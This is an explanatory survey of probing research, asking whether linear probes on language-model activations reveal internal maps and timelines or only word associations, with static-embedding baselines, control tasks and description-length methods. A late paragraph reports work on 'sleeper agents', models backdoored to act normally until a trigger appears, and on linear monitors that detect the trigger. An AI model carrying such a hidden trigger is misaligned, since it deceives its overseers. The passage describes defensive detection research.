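Accuracy improved once researchers trained on true coordinates. Belinkov traces probing to two papers from 2015, one of them about geography. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used static embeddings from Word2Vec, which learns them by predicting which words occur near each other. They used vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities to fit a separate logistic regression for each of several hundred facts in the public database Freebase.

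Latitude and longitude were the most accurately predicted group of numerical facts about countries. The typical prediction for a held-out country was wrong by about 7% of the length of the ranked list, compared with 30% for guessing the mean. The distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88 for held-out cities and 0.49 for countries. The raw similarity between two cities' vectors correlated with the distance between them at only 0.45 in absolute value, so the regression added a good deal, and it may do the same with vectors from Llama-2.

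Gupta and colleagues could also predict telephone calling codes well. Codes beginning with 2 belong to African countries, many beginning with 3 to southern and eastern Europe, and many beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a regression that picks up the region gets the code roughly right. The regression failed on the numerical country codes of the International Organization for Standardization, which run in roughly alphabetical order. Predicting calling codes well doesn't show that the vectors contain a scale of calling codes, and a sceptic can say the same of latitude, because any quantity that varies by region will be decodable from vectors that carry the region.

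The regression's errors had a similar origin. It put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius, and placed Central American countries too far towards South America. Gupta and colleagues describe these as cultural effects. People write about small tropical islands in similar ways, whichever ocean the islands are in.

Two years later, *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) tested word vectors by finding the linear transformation that best mapped them to the real positions of cities, then measuring how far the fitted positions were from the true ones. Linear fits from vectors to coordinates had therefore already been used to evaluate static embeddings six years before Gurnee and Tegmark's paper.

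Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared static vectors with transformers. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, put each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X", and extracted activations from GPT-2 and from two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which read a sentence in both directions. For Word2Vec, they used the fixed vector for the name. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the cities' coordinates.

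To allow for what a probe can learn by itself, they also trained each one on shuffled coordinates, ten times over, and reported the share of the shuffled error that disappeared with the real coordinates:

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}.$$

With the linear probe, for instance, Word2Vec had an average error of 3,447 km on the real coordinates and 6,870 km on the shuffled ones, which gives a score of 0.498. A score of 0 would mean the real coordinates were no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

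| Vectors | Linear probe: error | Linear probe: PER | Neural network: error | Neural network: PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 0.498 | 2,612 km | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 km | 0.454 | 4,195 km | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 km | 0.555 | 3,315 km | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 km | 0.398 | 4,278 km | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 km | 0.466 | 3,876 km | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 0.364 | 4,613 km | 0.424 |

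Word2Vec beat every transformer when the probe was a neural network, and every one except BERT-large when the probe was linear. GPT-2, the only one of these transformers that predicts the next word, as Llama-2 does, came last. Liétard and colleagues conclude that language models capture only limited geographic knowledge and that processing context gave no significant advantage over fixed vectors. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, however, so a still larger model might beat Word2Vec.

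According to Barenholtz, Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the earlier studies covered few cities and used small models. The first objection is fair for Louwerse and Zwaan, who used 50 cities, but less so for Liétard and colleagues, who used 3,527. The objection about model size is stronger. BERT-large has activations of 1,024 entries, while the largest Llama-2 has 8,192, and an average error of 3,000 km is much worse than an $R^2$ of 0.91. But this shows only that the older methods were less accurate on different places, not how well they would do on Gurnee and Tegmark's.

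### The same places with averaged word vectors

In the October 2026 version of his paper, Barenholtz ran ridge-regression probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's released datasets of places and historical figures. He kept their split between training and test items but replaced the language-model activations with static word embeddings from three standard sets, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. For names of several words, he averaged the word vectors, so the vector for "Dallas County" is halfway between those for "Dallas" and "County".

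| Vectors | World places, $R^2$ | Year of death, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, as Gurnee and Tegmark reported | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The first version of the paper reported scores as high as 0.87 for static vectors, but those scores came from a hand-picked set of about 100 large cities. Barenholtz has since dropped that set, and only the later scores can be compared directly with Gurnee and Tegmark's.

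About half the variance in coordinates is thus available without any processing of context. But averaged word vectors can overstate or understate what word associations contribute. Some of their success may come from the spelling of names that include a state or are plainly French or Japanese. Garg's predictor, which used only spelling, scored 0.61 on world places. Averaging also loses information by discarding word order and combining each word's different meanings. "Paris", for example, has one vector for both the capital of France and the town in Texas.

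A transformer can use the rest of the name to work out which place it refers to, and that alone could explain some of its advantage. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns fixed vectors from Wikipedia for entities as well as words. A town's entity vector reflects the words that appear near mentions of that town, separately from other places with the same name.

### Vectors for particular places and people

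Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table shows each method's score on the same held-out items (5,984 places and 4,707 figures).

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, $R^2$ | Median error | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
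| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows are the cleanest comparison because the same tool learned both kinds of vector from the same text. Supplying the place's identity raises the score from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude and from 0.66 to 0.79 for longitude, without any computation over its name.

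For dates, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B and better than Pythia. The difference in $R^2$ from Llama-2-7B is 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.05. If Llama-2-7B's score on year of death is evidence that it has an internal timeline, then the similar score of these fixed vectors is evidence that they have one too.

For places, by contrast, Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ is about 0.11 higher than the entity vectors', with an interval from 0.07 to 0.24, and its median error is less than a third as large. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same $R^2$, yet Pythia's median error is half as large. This can happen because $R^2$ depends on squared errors. An error four times as large counts sixteen times as much, so a small share of places put on the wrong continent can lower $R^2$ as much as many moderate errors. Pythia must put most places fairly near their true positions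 and get some badly wrong, whereas the entity vectors are moderately wrong about many. Word associations recover a rough layout of the world, but Llama-2 recovers a more accurate one, and comparing $R^2$ alone understates the difference.

Activations have more entries than static vectors, but this does not explain the gap. When Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components, the same length as the static vectors, the scores on the wider set of places fell only from 0.88 for both coordinates to 0.86 and 0.87. Based on separate tests with country labels, he also attributes much of the models' advantage to putting places in the right country.

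All the scores in this comparison are somewhat higher than they would be on the full dataset, because places with an entity vector tend to be easier to predict. On places without one, Llama-2-7B scored 0.70 for latitude and 0.71 for longitude. The other methods that Barenholtz could test on those places declined by similar amounts, so the ranking is probably sound.

### Subtracting what word vectors predict

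Two sets of vectors could produce equal probe scores without containing the same information, because the predictions from each could be correct for a different half of the places. To measure how much the information overlaps, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that static vectors could predict and then probed the remainder.

Let $A$ be the matrix of activations, as before, and $S$ the matrix of averaged static vectors for the same names. He fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts $A$ from $S$ on the training items, again by ridge regression, and split the activations into two parts:

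$$A = SB + (A - SB).$$

The first part, $SB$, is what the static vectors predict, and the second, $A - SB$, is the remainder. Neither the fit nor the split uses any coordinates. He then trained a new probe on the remainder.

For Llama-2-7B, the subtraction lowered $R^2$ from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the static vectors. For year of death, $R^2$ fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33. Pythia's $R^2$ on places fell from 0.76 (latitude) and 0.79 (longitude) to between 0.20 and 0.29. Yet the subtracted part accounted for a third or less of the variance in the activations.

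Barenholtz ran two controls to test other explanations for the damage. Removing any third of the variance might damage a probe, so he removed random directions that held the same share. The regression might also capture useful information whatever its inputs, so he repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names, for instance predicting the activation for Lyon from the word vector for Osaka. The probe's performance hardly changed in either case. The damage therefore depends on what the word vectors encode about each name.

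Llama-2's probe score would drop by much the same amount if the model had a precise map, so the drop doesn't show that most of its apparent map is made of word associations. Suppose an activation stored the exact latitude $y$ along one direction, and static word vectors predicted it as $\hat y$ with an $R^2$ of 0.5. Subtracting this prediction would leave $y - \hat y$. In a least-squares fit, this error is uncorrelated with the prediction and accounts for the other half of the variance, so a probe on the remainder would score 0.5. The score would fall from 1 to 0.5 only because word vectors also contain rough information about latitude.

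More generally, if the activations already include everything that the static vectors carry about location, we should expect

$$R^2_{\text{remainder}} \approx R^2_{\text{activations}} - R^2_{\text{static}}.$$

GloVe and Word2Vec scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on their own on the items in this test. The formula gives a remainder of 0.31 to 0.41 for Llama-2, where Barenholtz found 0.27 to 0.39, and 0.22 to 0.29 for Pythia, where he found 0.20 to 0.29. The size of the drop therefore follows almost entirely from scores he had already reported.

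The test does support a narrower claim, that Llama-2's decodable geography includes the geography of word associations and adds to it. The match suggests that the activations contain nearly all the geographic information in the static word vectors. Consistent with this, adding those vectors to the activations raised the probe's $R^2$ by at most 0.01. The subtraction cannot show whether the model holds the shared part as a set of associations or as a map that agrees with them. Barenholtz notes that both kinds of vector carry country and century, so the overlap could be mostly that information.

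### Words that track longitude

Static vectors let researchers look for the words behind a prediction. Barenholtz took 15,923 frequent words, leaving out country names and other geographic terms. For each word, he calculated how similar its GloVe vector was to the averaged name vector of each of 33,500 places, then correlated those similarities with the places' coordinates.

Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". Names of western places are closer to words connected with American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue", "baylor" and "anaheim". Much of the English text about places in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia uses British conventions, while most text about the United States does not. None of these words refers to longitude, but a regression can combine many such clues to predict the correct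 hemisphere.

The words correlated with southern latitudes include "mozambican", "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue". Those correlated with northern latitudes are a mix of academic words such as "theorem" and the names of companies and politicians, which Barenholtz declines to interpret. The strongest correlations reach 0.45. He selected these words from thousands for their extreme correlations, so the lists illustrate how a probe could work but do not show which words it relies on.

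In a second test, Barenholtz measured how much the probe depended on particular groups of words. He found the directions in GloVe along which country names vary, removed them (up to 20 of the 300 dimensions) from the place vectors, and retrained the probe. The latitude score, originally 0.47, fell by 0.095, about three times as much as when he removed the directions of comparable random words. For latitude, climate and region words also mattered more than random words, though less than country names, while words for the cardinal directions mattered no more than random words. Most of the signal remained even without the country-name directions. It seems to be spread over a large part of the vocabulary, which fits the idea that many weak associations combine to give a coordinate.

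### How far the comparison goes

Barenholtz's argument depends mainly on the entity vectors, which have two advantages over a language model. He supplies the identity of each entity, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets. He therefore presents them as an existence proof, rather than a fair comparison, that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of a probe's performance once the entity has been identified (for example, which Lyon is meant).

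Averaged word vectors have the opposite weakness, since they ignore word order and probably understate what associations can provide. The two baselines therefore give only a rough range for what associations can provide. On latitude, for the same places, GloVe scores 0.48 and the entity vectors score 0.79, both below Llama-2-7B's 0.89.

Llama-2-7B is also the largest model in the comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest claims concern a model ten times the size, whose score on year of death was 0.05 higher. That difference could be enough to put the larger model ahead of the baseline on dates, where Llama-2-7B only tied it. Barenholtz says researchers should run the baseline against larger models, which might also generalize better to regions missing from the probe's training data. The test doesn't include interventions, which could show whether a model uses what a probe finds.

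Within those limits, the work supports Barenholtz's fairly modest conclusion that accurate decoding and success on held-out names are not enough to show that a language model encodes more than word associations, because the entity vectors are also accurate on held-out names. He does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Their advantage over fixed vectors could come from a more sophisticated encoding of the same associations or from something of a different kind, and his comparisons cannot fully separate the two.

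He proposes that future studies report every decoding result alongside the result from static embeddings on the same items, and describe both the size and the kind of the model's advantage. The model may sort items more finely in the way associations already do, or it may have a structure that associations do not provide. A higher score shows only the size of the advantage. To identify its kind, he recommends testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and neighbouring words would suggest, or whole groups left out of the probe's training data. For example, a story might move a French-sounding town to Japan. If the probe's output followed the story's description and not the name's associations, the probe would be using information that fixed vectors cannot supply.

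The first step is easy because static embeddings are free to download and the comparison needs no access to the language model. Barenholtz also applied the baseline to published probes for pain and emotions, and found that averaged word vectors reproduced part of the evidence for both.

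## The case that a probe's success alone says little about the model

Some researchers have raised objections that apply to any probe, whether it predicts latitude or parts of speech. These objections are neutral on whether language models contain maps. Most date from about 2018 to 2022 and come from work on grammar, with models much smaller than Llama-2. They start from the fact that a probe is itself a trained model, so a good score could be due to the activations or to what the probe learned from its labels.

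### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labeled text.

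A control task replaces the real labels with meaningless ones. For each distinct word $v$ in the collection, Hewitt and Liang drew a label $C(v)$ at random, with common labels more likely, so that each label appeared about as often as in the real data. They then gave every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence. If "run" drew the label for adjectives, it counted as an adjective everywhere. For a sentence with words $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the correct answers are

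$$C(x_1),\, C(x_2),\, \dots,\, C(x_T).$$

Knowing grammar doesn't help with these labels. The probe has to recognize each word from its activation and reproduce the label that the word had in the training data. It can do this only for words that appear in both the training and the test sentences, and for the rest it has to guess. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

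| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large nonlinear probe also gets 92.8% of the meaningless labels right. Its success on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since it could have done nearly as well by memorizing a label for each word. The linear probe is less able to memorize, but it still gets 71.2% of the meaningless labels right, which is a lot for labels with no pattern.

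Shrinking the probes made them more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also helped, presumably because a grammatical rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training and was the most common way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

A more selective probe isn't always the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on this task and 93.0% on its control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0%, so it may have missed information that ELMo stores in a more complicated form. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on both their materials and their skill.

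*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Part of the explanation may be that activations contain the identity of each word, which the control task requires. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting the control score does not isolate the model's contribution to the accuracy.

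### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with a randomly weighted one. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes on untrained networks tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
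|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes for part of speech score 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on random layers. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognize the word is right most of the time, and random layers preserve enough of each word vector for this. Selectivity separates the networks better. Probes are less able to memorize words from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained layers, so Hewitt and Liang infer that accuracy on the second layer depends more on grammar that ELMo learned. Zhang and Bowman found that trained networks also did much better than untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

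An untrained version of Llama-2 would start by giving each token a random vector, but a probe could still learn that certain tokens are common in French names and others in Japanese ones. Garg's spelling predictor, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 on world places, gives a rough idea of how much location information a probe could get this way, although the random layers might make it harder to extract. A higher score on the trained model would therefore show that training contributed something. Static word vectors are a more demanding comparison because they already contain associations learned from text.

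The choice of probe matters for this baseline too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that even a randomly initialized network can appear to implement a proposed algorithm if the mapping from its activations to the algorithm's steps is complex enough.

### Charging the probe for its effort

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for the effort of probing and needs no such search. They treat probing as sending a message. Alice has the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

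If both already have a probe that gives each label a probability $p(y \mid x)$, the message costs

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely labels costs $\log_2 45 \approx 5.5$ bits. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, and a fair total has to include the cost of giving it to him.

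One way to include this cost is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to send the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

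where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ items. A probe that learns from a few examples saves bits from early on, while one that needs most of the data to reach the same final accuracy pays for a long stretch of bad predictions.

The other method, the variational code, sends the weights themselves:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L_\theta].$$

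Here $L_\theta$ is the code length $L$ of the labels under a probe with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weights' distribution from $\alpha$, which gives the code length of the probe. The second is the average code length of the labels. Weights whose exact values matter little need only a short code, because Alice can send them imprecisely.

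Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control. The table gives the results for the online code. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before ELMo processes any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real labels | Accuracy: control | Length: real labels | Length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
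| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the nonlinear probe is more accurate on the meaningless labels than on the real ones, because a fixed vector makes each word easy to recognize but doesn't encode its role in the sentence. The real labels still have a shorter description length, which means they are easier to learn. The two lengths differ by a factor of 1.7 at layer 0, less than the factor of two that Voita and Titov give for all layers, and by a factor of more than five at layer 1. The variational code also removed neurons that the probe didn't need. On layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the meaningless ones.

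Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy wrongly favoured the control task in eight, and description length never did. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. For phrase labelling with ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 86.4% for the trained network and 77.6% for the untrained one. The online code was nearly twice as long for the untrained network (1,081 kilobits against 570).

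The idea also applies to coordinates. If a probe's errors are roughly normally distributed, it saves about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$ bits per coordinate compared with guessing the mean, or 1.7 bits when $R^2$ is 0.91. An online code would add up these savings as the number of training names grows. A probe that reached 0.91 after a hundred names would be much better evidence of a ready-made layout than one that needed thirty thousand, because a hundred names are too few to teach it a separate latitude for every country. Feuerstein and colleagues used close to the least data possible, building their axes from two pairs of places.

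### The argument that a strong probe measures only the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't calculate the second quantity directly, but the average cost of the labels under any probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is at least as large. Therefore

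$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A more accurate probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so on this definition researchers should always use the best probe they can train. Also on this definition, a probe can predict the labels of new items only if the activations contain information about them, so Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has merely learned the task is a false choice.

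But the same definition makes mutual information useless for studying what a network has learned. The network computes its activations from a sentence $S$ by some function $f$, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the label:

$$I(T;f(S)) \le I(T;S).$$

If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle run the computation backwards and recover the sentence. Applying the inequality to this reverse step gives

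$$I(T;S) = I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big) \le I(T;f(S)),$$

so the two quantities are equal. The assumption is mild, since two long vectors of real numbers almost never match exactly. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its own grammar, and it would get the same answer from an untrained network that satisfied the assumption.

A perfect probe could identify the place name from the network's activation and then look up its coordinates. An ordinary probe is given coordinates only for the training places, so it can't look up a place outside that set. The theorem applies to the best possible probe, but a held-out score depends on what a particular probe can learn from a limited number of examples. Because of that limit, the score can provide some information about the network.

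Pimentel and colleagues used large nonlinear probes to compare BERT with static fastText vectors on parts of speech in 11 languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's label was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, so processing the context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. With perfect probes it could never do worse, because an ideal probe could identify each word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's worse results to limited training data. On labels for grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%.

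They also raise two objections to control tasks. First, a control task gives each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. Second, the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The second objection seems even stronger for geography, because nobody can derive the location of Lyon from a rule.

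### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any, and they recommend that researchers study this, but they don't define ease. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough to measure it, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it has enough neurons.

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that researchers trade off a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and argues that either measure alone is easy to game. For example, a probe that always guesses the most common label is as simple as possible but provides no information about the network. Description length is one possible definition of complexity, and the paper mentions Voita and Titov's work on it.

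Under any of these definitions, ease depends on the kind of probe and usually on the amount of training data. Llama-2's score of 0.91, for example, comes from a linear probe trained on tens of thousands of places. Pimentel and colleagues, citing Saphra and Lopez, write that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later computation could easily use.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily a probe can be credited with information that is available elsewhere. It tested whether a language model's activations, recorded before the model chose a path in a symbolic world, reveal what lies along a path it did not choose. The probe got 2.0% of the matched pairs of worlds right, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion also noticed that a probe could succeed by elimination, because identifying the chosen path can reveal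 the answer about the others. A later version of the experiment kept the activations for the candidate paths identical within each pair, and accuracy was 52.1%, not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance.

### What held-out names rule out

Control tasks show that probes can memorize, but memorizing individual places would not help with held-out coordinates. Suppose a researcher gives every place a random latitude and fits a probe by ordinary least squares, without a penalty. If $A$ holds the activations of the $n$ training names, with $p$ entries each, and $Y$ holds the random latitudes, the predictions for the training names are

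$$\hat Y = HY, \qquad H = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ finds the closest match to $Y$ that any weighted sum of the columns of $A$ can produce. When $Y$ is pure noise, the expected share of its variance that the probe fits is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$ divided by $n$, which equals $p/n$. For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 weights per coordinate and about 31,700 training names,

$$\frac{p}{n} = \frac{4{,}096}{31{,}700} \approx 0.13.$$

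The probe would account for 13% of the variance in meaningless latitudes, or 26% for the largest Llama-2 model, whose activations have twice as many entries.

This advantage disappears on held-out names. Their random latitudes are unrelated to anything in the training data, so no method can be expected to beat an $R^2$ of 0. The unpenalized probe would do worse, scoring roughly −0.15 if the activations are close to normally distributed, because the weights that fitted noise in the training set add errors on new names. A well-chosen ridge penalty would raise the score to about 0.

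Hewitt and Liang's control behaves differently because the same words occur in their training and test sentences. A probe that memorized the random label for "run" will be right each time "run" appears in the test. A place name normally appears in only one of the two sets, so memorizing it doesn't improve the probe's test score. The probe cannot have scored 0.91 by memorizing places one by one, however many weights it has.

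A probe can do well on held-out names by learning one value per group, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's example of a network that represents only countries. If a researcher assigned each country a random latitude and gave that value to every place in it, a probe on such a network could reach a high held-out $R^2$ on labels that contain no geography. A useful control task for coordinates would therefore need to assign random values to whole groups, such as countries, instead of individual names.

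*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for a different problem. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. The probes did better than this second control in all 50 cases tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they had detected more than position.

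### Information that the training task did not require

A network may not need the information that a probe finds in its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset.

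They kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help the network tell the three answers apart. They trained one network on these 69,652 pairs and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The words that carried the property in the probe's training set did not appear in its test set, so memorizing them could not help.

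The table gives the probes' accuracy for one type of network, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which the networks began with either GloVe vectors or random word vectors.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training | Started from GloVe | Started from random vectors |
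|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 76.5% | 67.7% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 72.3% | 63.9% |

Ravichander and colleagues found that removing any use for the property from the training task lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.7 points across four types of network. Accuracy fell much more when the networks started from random word vectors instead of GloVe, so much of what the probes found had come from GloVe and not from the training task. On artificial data, probes recovered properties from the networks with accuracy well above chance, even when the properties were random noise with respect to the task.

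These networks were small, none of them were transformers, and the result doesn't apply directly to maps. Information about where Lyon is sometimes helps a language model predict text, for instance when the next word is the name of a nearby town. But the experiments show that one can't infer this benefit from a probe's success. Llama-2 could encode latitude because latitude correlates with language, climate and other things that help it predict words, even if the coordinate itself had no use.

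### What reviews recommend

Barez and colleagues, citing Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, write that a probe's high accuracy does not imply that the property it decodes affects the model's output. They add that the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. They recommend using probes to establish that information is present, to compare layers and to suggest hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against concluding from a low score that a network lacks a property, and against using probes to evaluate a model's safety.

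They recommend that new studies use the simplest adequate probe, with control tasks and random representations as baselines. They also want researchers to report results for all layers instead of only the best one, and to check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits. A claim that the model uses the information needs a separate causal test.

Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which decodability is enough. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A linear detector built from activations on a few generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Such a monitor only has to detect that the trigger is active, so it can work even if later layers never use the direction it measures.

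## Whether probes read positions or country and century labels

A probe can map held-out places well by learning one position for each country, a problem Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. They expected Llama-2 to have a yes-or-no feature for each country, almost perpendicular to the others. A probe could likewise produce a timeline by learning one date for each century.

### A good map from three country labels

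Suppose three countries are centred at latitudes of 60, 40 and 10 degrees, and each has one town 5 degrees north of its centre and another 5 degrees south. A network has three features, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. Each equals 1 for places in its own country and 0 for all others, and the network holds no other geographical information. From the training labels, a probe learns each country's average latitude and predicts

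$$\hat y = 60c_1 + 40c_2 + 10c_3.$$

Every prediction is wrong by 5 degrees, so the squared errors for the six towns add up to 150. Guessing the overall mean of 36.7 degrees for every town would give 2,683. Therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{150}{2683} \approx 0.94.$$

This score is higher than the 0.91 that the largest Llama-2 model reached on the world dataset, though the network cannot identify which country is furthest north.

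We can show that the map came from the probe by moving the countries. If we put the first at 10 degrees, the second at 60 and the third at 40, and keep each town 5 degrees from its country's new centre, a probe trained on these false latitudes learns the weights 10, 60 and 40 and again has an $R^2$ of 0.94. If the network held one accurate number for latitude and no country features, the probe would do badly on the false map, because the best straight-line fit from the true latitudes to the false ones has an $R^2$ of only 0.17.

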